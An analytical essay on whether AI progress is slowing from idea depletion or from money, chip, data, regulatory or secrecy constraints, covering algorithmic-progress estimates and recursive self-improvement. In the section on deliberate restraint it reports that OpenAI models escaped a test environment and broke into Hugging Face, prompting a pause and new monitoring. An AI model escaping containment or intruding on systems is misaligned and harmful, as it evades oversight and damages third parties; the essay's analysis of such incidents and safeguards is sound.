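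The rewards for better AI grew enormously during the stall, but pretraining progress did not pick up for about two years. Incentives could still explain this, because reinforcement learning gained more capability per dollar, so the growing rewards may have drawn effort away from pretraining. The arrival of new tools doesn't settle the cause either, since larger computers and useful research agents arrived close together and both could have helped.

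The speed of the restart is the strongest evidence. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell further in 2026 than in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This counts against the belief that pretraining had permanently run out of ideas or text. It also fits poorly with gradual depletion, which should have slowed progress further unless effort grew greatly or someone opened a new line of research.

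Sutskever may still have been right that ordinary internet text was scarce. Companies could have got around the shortage by using AI-written text or by learning more from each page. OpenAI's loss series also covers only code, which AI can produce in large quantities and computers can check. A loss series on newly written prose would better test his diagnosis.

### What compute figures would add

The restart can't show which of the remaining explanations is right, because a lower loss can come from more compute, better methods or both. Suppose that, with unchanged methods, ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by 0.05. A company could then lower it by 0.10 in any of these ways:

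| | Training compute | Progress with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Larger computers only | 100 times as much | none |
| Both | 10 times as much | methods 10 times as efficient |
| Better methods only | unchanged | methods 100 times as efficient |

All three histories produce the same graph of loss over time. In the first, the company has found no better methods, and its progress will slow when it can no longer buy so many more chips, whereas in the last, its researchers have found many better methods. Raschka has asked for loss plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show whether newer models reach a lower loss with the same compute.

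Compute figures for each model would show how much of the improvement came from larger computers and how much from better methods, but not where the methods came from. An improvement that human researchers developed in 2024 and first used in Spud would look the same in those figures as one that an AI agent found in early 2026. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to publish when each major improvement first worked in a small experiment and how much of that experiment its agents did.

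## Are ideas in AI research getting harder to find?

Researchers separate better methods from larger computers by measuring *algorithmic progress*, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. If a new model matches last year's best with a third of the training compute, methods have become three times as efficient. Better training data also counts as a better method, so the term is slightly misleading.

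Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Kaplan also said that outsiders typically overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. If they overestimate it more for recent models than for older ones, they have been underestimating algorithmic progress.

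### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The simplest approach is to choose a level of capability, find the models that have reached it and measure how fast the required compute fell. With only a few models, the estimate can be absurd. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

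Other researchers fit an equation that links capability to compute and release date across many models. This uses more of the data but requires more assumptions. Some equations assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time, although the companies with the largest computers may also have the best methods. An Epoch AI researcher concedes that, because of this mistake, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of his estimates.

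Epoch AI collected the main results, which include those of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and other studies by Ho and colleagues, Whitfill and colleagues, and Scher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used three methods.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
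| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, overall best guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, simple regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |

Estimates of algorithmic progress tend to be much higher when they include models that are catching up with the frontier. A company can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3 percent of the compute. Most estimates leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but doesn't reduce the compute needed to surpass it by as much.

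Measured progress also depends on the choice of target. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition network, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. It warns that this may greatly understate progress, because a 2012 target doesn't capture the new abilities of the best networks of 2019. AlexNet's methods could have matched those abilities only with an astronomical amount of compute, if at all.

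Most of these estimates also miss much of the progress in reinforcement learning, because companies publish little about how much compute it takes. Allowing for that progress, the Epoch AI researcher guesses that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it falls between twofold and 50-fold. The evidence shows that progress is fast, but not whether it sped up or slowed down from one year to the next.

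### The returns parameter

Methods can improve quickly even while ideas get harder to find, if companies put enough more people and computers into the search. The *returns parameter*, r, measures improvement relative to effort. It is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For example, r is 1 if efficiency doubles, 2 if it quadruples, and 0.5 if it rises by 41 percent, which is half a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

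When progress is steady, one can estimate r from yearly growth:

r = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effort)

In the idea production function, r equals λ ÷ β. With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about 5 for computer chips and 0.3 for the American economy. By their definition, ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, but a field with a higher r needs less growth in research effort to sustain the same rate of progress.

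The value of r would matter even more if AI did all the research. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of software efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. The first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how long the next ones take.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
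| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |

When r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the one before, but the AI researchers work twice as fast by then, so they finish in 71 percent of the time. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort, so it takes twice as long even though the researchers work twice as fast. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. Progress speeds up by itself only if r is above 1, and only until it reaches some limit that the example leaves out.

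Published estimates of r for AI software range from below 1 to above 1, according to Epoch AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an r of about 1, on the assumption that efficiency and effort have both grown about threefold a year. If efficiency has instead grown tenfold a year, the same formula gives about 2.1.

Effort is at least as hard to measure as efficiency. It includes researchers, compute for experiments and, increasingly, AI agents. Suppose a company doubles its research staff every year and increases its compute for experiments 3.3-fold, while efficiency grows threefold. Then r is about 1.6 if only researchers matter and about 0.9 if only compute matters. The right weights would be easier to estimate if companies added researchers without adding compute, but they usually add both. Cunningham and colleagues report that an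 attempt to separate their contributions using changes in their relative prices was inconclusive.

One proposed method weights each input by its share of research spending, assuming that companies spend their money where it helps most. Companies don't publish those shares, and the missing data matters more now that they use AI agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. An analyst who leaves the agents out will underestimate the growth of research effort and so overestimate r.

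Judging by these figures, ideas in AI research seem to be getting harder to find, though probably much more slowly than in the economy as a whole. An r of 1 corresponds to a β of 1, whereas Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of a little over 3 for the United States.

### Methods that need large computers

Some of the measured progress may not come from new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured how much compute well-known improvements save by training small language models with and without them. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Combined, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. By contrast, an earlier study had estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

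Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the missing gain to two changes that help more as compute grows. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, a design introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all large language models since. In their experiments, transformers needed about an eighth of the compute that LSTMs did to reach an easy target, and about a 29th to reach a harder one. They extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the trend level of compute for notable models in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, which added a 3.7-fold gain at that scale.

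Including the smaller improvements, the total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. These totals are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to roughly 100,000 times the compute used in their largest LSTM experiments. They also excluded reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, measured algorithmic progress would slow whenever compute grew more slowly, even if researchers had as many good ideas as before. They assume that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year even if nobody improves the transformer. If compute only doubled each year, the same relationship implies growth of about 27 percent. Someone who saw only these two rates might conclude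 that ideas were running out, when the cause was slower growth in compute.

A shortage of compute could also make good ideas harder to recognise. A method that looks mediocre in a small experiment may be excellent in a large one, and the reverse happens too. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company that can't afford large experiments will miss some of its best ideas and waste time on bad ones.

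The size of the distortion depends on the older method used for comparison. A series of ever larger transformers shows rapid progress when compared with LSTMs, but none after the first step when compared with a slightly simpler transformer, because the advantage over that transformer stays at about twofold at every scale.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably compare their methods with the previous year's, which keeps the distortion small. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the 2026 methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. When tested with only 10^25 operations, the 2026 methods match what the 2025 methods would have achieved with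 2.5 × 10^25, so they look 2.5 times as efficient.

In this example, correcting for scale lowers r by about a quarter. That would matter if r were close to 1, but hardly at all if it were 2. Davidson made up the numbers and is guessing at how companies calculate r, so companies would have to publish r with and without the correction to show how large the correction is.

Recent progress also seems to depend less on growth in computing power than the LSTM comparison suggests. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's published training methods with each year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

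Patel and Han found that, with compute fixed at 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Compute was fixed, so larger computers can't explain this gain, but some of it may come from datasets that resemble the benchmarks more closely, and the experiments were small.

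Their result also makes it harder to tell whether ideas are running out. Researchers might run short of new model designs while they still have many ways to select, clean or write training text. Counting only new designs would then make the field look exhausted when its researchers had moved on to improving data.

### A race with fixed rules

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that keeps the hardware fixed, so faster times don't come from more computing power. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. The fastest time wins, and the organisers publish the date and code of every record.

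The starting program took 45 minutes in May 2024. By January 2025 contestants had cut the time to about three minutes, a 15-fold improvement in eight months. They needed much of the rest of 2025 to get below two and a half minutes, a further improvement of only about 1.2-fold.

These times look like diminishing returns, and a shortage of chips can't explain them because the hardware never changed. But some of the early gains came from replacing an old recipe with methods that researchers elsewhere already knew, so later months look worse by comparison. Nobody recorded how many hours the contestants worked, so we can't calculate r.

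The contest rewards programmers for keeping the chips busier as well as for finding ways to train with less calculation. The gains from keeping chips busier have a low limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program using half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

By one estimate, algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. A few slow months in one contest are therefore weak evidence that AI research as a whole is short of ideas. The contest's three-minute training runs also can't show the benefit of methods that help only in much larger runs.

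### Can better AI make up for harder ideas?

If better AI speeds up AI research, the field could keep its pace even as ideas get harder to find. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam argued that this self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Naam still expects very rapid progress, but not a sudden explosion.

Naam illustrates the loop's strength with a chart that cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues' own rough calculation gives a smaller gap. With r at 1, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that each point raises it by about 9 percent.

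In this model, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, effort doubles too, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. If each point raises effort by 9 percent, effort grows only by about half, so each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before. The feedback from efficiency to research effort would then have to be about 1.7 times as strong to keep the doublings from slowing.

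The same model produces a gap of five to ten times only if AI raises research productivity by 1.5 to 3 percent per point. Naam has some reason to prefer a low figure, since AI agents do much worse on OpenAI's real research tasks than on benchmarks, and engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them. But the calculation is just as sensitive to r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, so the reported 9 percent would be enough to sustain the loop.

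Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough and say the 9 percent figure has been rising. They also warn that AI may speed up only some kinds of research. Suppose training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute would fall by 45 percent, and even if that step came to use no compute at all, the saving would be only half. The field would have a burst of progress and then slow down until AI could improve the other step too.

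Newer evidence arrived in November with METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Davidson divides the loop into three links and asks what the assessment implies for each:

- *Better AI adds research labour.* Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because the amount of labour rose a lot while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress.
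- *More labour adds research effort.* He thinks this link is slightly stronger. Anthropic sped up although its training compute didn't grow any faster, so a lack of compute had not made extra labour useless. It could still limit the speed-up later.
- *More effort produces better AI.* This link looks a bit stronger, because some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress becoming easier.

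Davidson concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely than he had thought but "could still go either way". His view is therefore closer to Naam's than their headlines suggest. Both expect fast progress whether or not the loop sustains itself, and both think the data are poor.

Naam and Davidson disagree about how much research each improvement in AI adds, which is the first of Davidson's links. Naam thinks each improvement adds little, because agents struggle with real research. Davidson takes METR's report at face value and thinks each one adds a lot. METR's judgement carries some weight because it saw Anthropic's internal data, but outsiders can't check most of its reasoning.

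If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was just late to adopt reinforcement learning, most of the evidence for the first link disappears. Davidson replies to such doubts that anyone who accepts the acceleration but doesn't credit AI labour must believe that research effort has become more productive, unless hiring or compute for experiments also sped up. That is true for the period METR studied, but a single new method can raise productivity for a year or two before the gains fade, as has happened with new tools in other fields. A temporary rise like that would not show that AI research can keep accelerating.

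An acceleration at Anthropic does not show that the loop could sustain itself, because the company was also adding people and chips. A better test would give similar research teams the same chips and either an older or a newer AI model. METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 was close to this, and people with the newer model worked about 1.8 times as fast. If the two AI models were ten ECI points apart, the speedup would be about 6 percent per point. That is more than Naam's argument implies in this model but less than the 15 percent needed when r is 1. AI probably helps less with research that is harder to specify.

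## How AI could slow without running out of ideas

AI progress could slow while researchers still had plenty of good ideas to try. Investors might stop paying for computers, suppliers might fail to deliver enough chips and electricity, or companies might use up the best training data. Governments or the companies themselves might also decide to slow development. Outsiders could easily mistake any of these for a shortage of ideas, but each would show up differently in budgets, prices and the models.

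### Money

The companies building AI increasingly pay for it by borrowing. The Bank of England estimates that AI-related bond sales by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Edge Singapore reports that the Bank predicted in December 2025 that the world would spend about $5 trillion on AI over five years, about half of it from outside finance, mostly debt.

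The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular arrangement, a chipmaker might invest in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. If the AI company's sales disappoint, the chipmaker loses both a customer and part of its investment. The Bank warns that such connections make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. It also notes that since July investors have repeatedly changed their expectations of AI companies' earnings.

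Trouble in the bond market could affect AI research because cloud companies borrow to build data centres and rent them to AI developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some developers mainly rent their computers from other companies. The developers pay the rent partly from sales and partly with investors' money. Higher interest rates alone would do limited damage. A $10 billion loan repaid evenly over five years costs about $2.3 billion a year at 5 percent interest and $2.5 billion at 8 percent.

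It would be much worse if investors stopped funding developers altogether. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, spends $15 billion on serving its customers and another $15 billion on research, and gets the remaining $10 billion from investors. If they withdraw, it has only $5 billion left for research, a cut of two thirds. If its sales then grow by half and the cost of serving customers grows in proportion, it can afford $7.5 billion for research, still half the original budget.

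A withdrawal is a worry because AI's returns are hard to find. Stanford University's AI100 study asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, and the latest panel concluded in November 2026 that "AI is not yet paying its way". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that the panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. Quartz cites an estimate that AI had contributed 0.01 percentage points to productivity.

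However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that AI companies' revenue was rising at historically fast rates while their spending on computing reached record levels. A data centre under construction adds to spending now and to sales later, so returns look poor during any rapid expansion, including one that eventually succeeds. The panel's finding shows that investors are paying for future profits, and it is too early to say whether they will get them.

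AI could also become more useful without becoming more profitable. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026, American consumers were getting $172 billion more value a year from generative AI than they paid for it, up from $112 billion the year before. Most of the tools were free or nearly free. Developers don't receive this extra value as revenue, so they can't use it to repay loans.

Fast copying would widen the gap between usefulness and profit. Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a rival matches it and competition removes the profit. The developer earns $12 billion if its lead lasts a year, but only $3 billion, less than it spent, if the lead lasts three months. Customers get cheap access nine months sooner with the shorter lead. Under the investment rule, a company that expected a three-month lead would not develop the model. Some such copying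 may be happening between countries. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had practically closed, despite America's lead in investment.

If a lack of money caused a slowdown, research budgets would fall before progress did, while yield would hold steady or rise at first. Chips would also become cheaper to rent, because a bankrupt data centre's computers would still work and its new owner would want customers. A crash would hurt start-ups that depend on investors more than a company such as Google, which can pay for research from its other businesses. Academic AI researchers had no comparable source of money when governments cut their funding in the 1970s.

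Spending on AI was still growing in late 2026, so the financial warnings are about what could happen and don't explain any slowdown so far.

### Chips and power

The supply of computing power is growing more slowly than it did at the start of the boom. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

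Slower growth in sales affects the total stock of chips only gradually. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and chipmakers add 60 a year. If production stays at that level, the stock still grows by 60 percent in the first year, 38 percent in the second and 27 percent in the third. A chip shortage would therefore probably slow AI over several years, whereas lenders can lose confidence in weeks.

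A leading developer's computing power can also grow faster than the world's total supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, for research, training and customers combined. At 12.5 percent, it could have quadrupled its computing power without any new chips being made, by raising its share to half of the world's supply. Several developers couldn't all do this at once, and trying would drive up the price of chips. Universities and small companies would run short first, so the best models could keep improving for some time after the shortage had begun to affect most of the field.

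Chips also need electricity and buildings to house them. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin. These votes were local, so companies can often build somewhere else, but each move takes time. The Bank of England lists uncertainty over the pace of data-centre construction among the reasons for recent swings in asset prices. A delay can also cause a financing problem, because the data centre's owner has to pay interest before it has any customers.

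The ballot measures are an institutional obstruction that could cause a shortage of inputs. If companies had chips in storage and power stations had electricity to spare, the obstacle would be permission to build. If the local grid had no capacity left, winning the vote wouldn't help until somebody expanded the grid.

In either case, the cost of renting chips should rise, and researchers should make less progress per dollar but about as much per unit of compute. The exception is methods that work best in very large training runs. A compute shortage would hide their benefits and make research look less productive than it was. Anthropic's acceleration suggests that training compute was not the tightest limit on its progress in 2026.

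### Data

The AI100 panel thinks the supply of data is also limiting progress. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), one of the panel's main conclusions is that scaling, or using ever more compute and data, is running into limits on both, so developers are turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. Constantin adds that the shortage is of new, high-quality data.

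Developers need more text to make good use of larger computers. Under a common rule for efficient training, they increase the size of the model and the amount of text in equal proportion. Since the compute required is roughly proportional to the product of the two, a company with 100 times as much compute should use a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. If compute grows fourfold a year, the amount of text has to double every year, and people don't write good new text nearly that fast.

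A company that runs out of new text can train a larger model on the same text, repeat the text during training or create artificial text. It still makes progress but gets less from each extra chip. The loss curves of 2026 show little sign of such a limit, though, since OpenAI's plateau ended and the curve Kaplan published for Anthropic kept falling.

The panel may still be right about ordinary text, because both companies measured loss on code, which computers can check automatically, unlike essays about grief or contract law. A data shortage should therefore slow progress on subjects where people have to judge the answers, while programming and mathematics continue to improve. But that pattern alone would not establish a data shortage, because reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer and so produces much the same pattern.

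A developer could separate the two explanations by training models of several sizes on the same text, then repeating the experiment with a large supply of new, expertly written text. If the new text helped the largest models much more than the smaller ones, the supply of text was holding back scaling. Readers can't see this difference if the developer publishes only its final loss.

A shortage of data is also hard to separate from a shortage of ideas. An oil company can't create oil by thinking of a better method, but an AI company can make a useless page useful by finding a better way to filter or rewrite it, which may explain some of the gains that Patel and Han found. The supply of data can therefore grow as long as researchers keep finding such methods. If those methods ran out, the resulting data shortage would be a case of idea depletion.

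### Rules and deliberate restraint

OpenAI slowed some of its research in the summer of 2026. Its models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy.

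OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and said that new security requirements had come at great cost and delayed research. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (2026) quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, as saying weeks after the break-in that the company was still "very far from everything running back to normal". The large run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that some smaller experiments were still on hold as of 1 September.

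If AI progress stopped completely for two weeks, outsiders would struggle to see it in capability scores. If models improve by 20 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they gain about 0.8 points in two weeks, while a single score can be off by two or three.

The new safeguards also require ongoing monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the model use it covers. With the same chips, the company can do about 83 percent as much of that work. If its computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it makes up the difference in less than two and a half months. This amount of monitoring would delay progress slightly without changing its long-run pace. Rules that slow every experiment could delay progress much more, because researchers would have to wait for each result before they could plan the next step.

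Several leaders of AI companies have proposed slowing down together. Acting together matters because a company that slows alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for companies to coordinate on "pacing the frontier", and Axios reports that all the leading developers have signed a letter under that name. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has stopped development.

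Pachocki makes a more specific proposal, in which each company would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to a certain level. Kaplan supports shared measures but objects to relying on loss. According to oaoage, he warns that developers could change their loss figures by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss could push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

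If companies followed such a limit, their loss curves would level off near the same value while capability scores kept rising. An analyst who didn't know about the agreement might see this as proof that pretraining had hit a wall. The limit would also restrict some companies more than others, since a developer that gets most of its gains from reinforcement learning could carry on almost as before.

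Restricting the computing power used for research would be harder to get around. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and have an independent auditor check the totals. Companies would then move chips from improving AI to serving customers and studying safety. In their example, the share of computing power used to improve AI falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

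That is a large cut, but growth would eventually undo it. If the company's total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, 19 percent of the new total would equal the amount used for research before the cut after about 16 months. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid self-improvement by AI, by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. Under their plan, research compute would fall while companies' total compute and sales kept growing, a pattern that a financial crash would not produce.

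Congress could also require restraint. In August 2026, lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In December, the AI policy publication Transformer compared three other major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

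The bill limiting capability growth would slow progress on the models companies use internally as well as the ones they sell. The bill regulating releases would mainly delay the public's access, at least until lost sales reduced research budgets.

### When public models fall behind internal ones

Most outside researchers can test only the models that companies release. If a company starts waiting longer before each release, its public models improve more slowly even though its internal ones don't. For steady progress, the relationship is simple:

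public pace = internal pace × (1 − rate at which the delay grows)

Suppose internal models gain 20 points a year, and over one year the delay before release grows from one month to four. Public models then advance by only nine months' worth of internal progress that year, or 15 points. If the delay stays at four months, public progress returns to 20 points a year. Secrecy can cause a lasting slowdown in public data only if companies keep lengthening the delay.

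In 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra while it strengthened protections against misuse, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released some models to selected partners first. The public version of a model can also be weaker than the version its developer tests. OpenAI published hacking scores for Astra with a special level of access, not the default settings most customers would get. An outsider who tested the default version might underestimate the model because it refused the task.

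Even complete access to finished models would leave much unknown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up research inside companies, and that measuring the speedup requires direct evidence from the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These figures would help, provided the evaluators could publish more of their evidence than METR could after its assessment.

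Secrecy about methods can also cause a real slowdown. If five companies each have to discover the same training method, the industry does the work five times. Publishing methods would remove much of this duplication, but might shorten the lead over competitors that makes investors willing to fund the research.

### Signs to watch

Outsiders can already follow part of the evidence through Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, which estimates how much compute five leading developers use. But its total combines research, training and serving customers, so a rising total could hide a cut in research. Audited figures on how companies divide their chips would help outsiders detect such a cut.

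Progress in other countries is an imperfect test of whether AI has run out of ideas. American rules don't bind Chinese laboratories, but followers can use published work and distillation to catch up with much less compute. An American pause therefore might not slow Chinese models until they had caught up. For the same reason, Chinese models staying close to American ones wouldn't show that chips matter little, even though Anthropic credits American export controls with helping to preserve the democracies' large lead in compute. The comparison becomes more informative if the leaders stop and the followers then pass them.

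The table shows what we would expect to see from each cause. Two causes can operate at once, and a shortage of data would often look like a shortage of ideas.

| Sign | Ideas run down | Money withdrawn | Chips or power short | Data short | Rules or restraint | Models withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gained per unit of compute | Falls | Holds or rises at first | Mostly holds | Falls, especially where computers can't check answers | Falls if safeguards use much compute | Seems to fall in public models only |
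| Private research budgets | Hold or grow at first | Fall before progress slows | Grow but buy less compute | Grow, with more spent on data | Move to safety or serving customers | Keep growing |
| Price of renting chips | Changes little at first | Falls | Rises | Changes little at first | Falls if research demand drops | Changes little |
| Internal and public models | Both slow | Both slow | Both slow | Both slow | Both slow under a training limit; mainly public ones under a release rule | Internal ones pull further ahead |
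| Progress in other countries | Slows there too as followers catch up | Continues where other funders pay | Continues where supply is better | Slows wherever developers rely on similar data | Continues where the rules don't apply | Continues, so foreign rivals seem to catch up |
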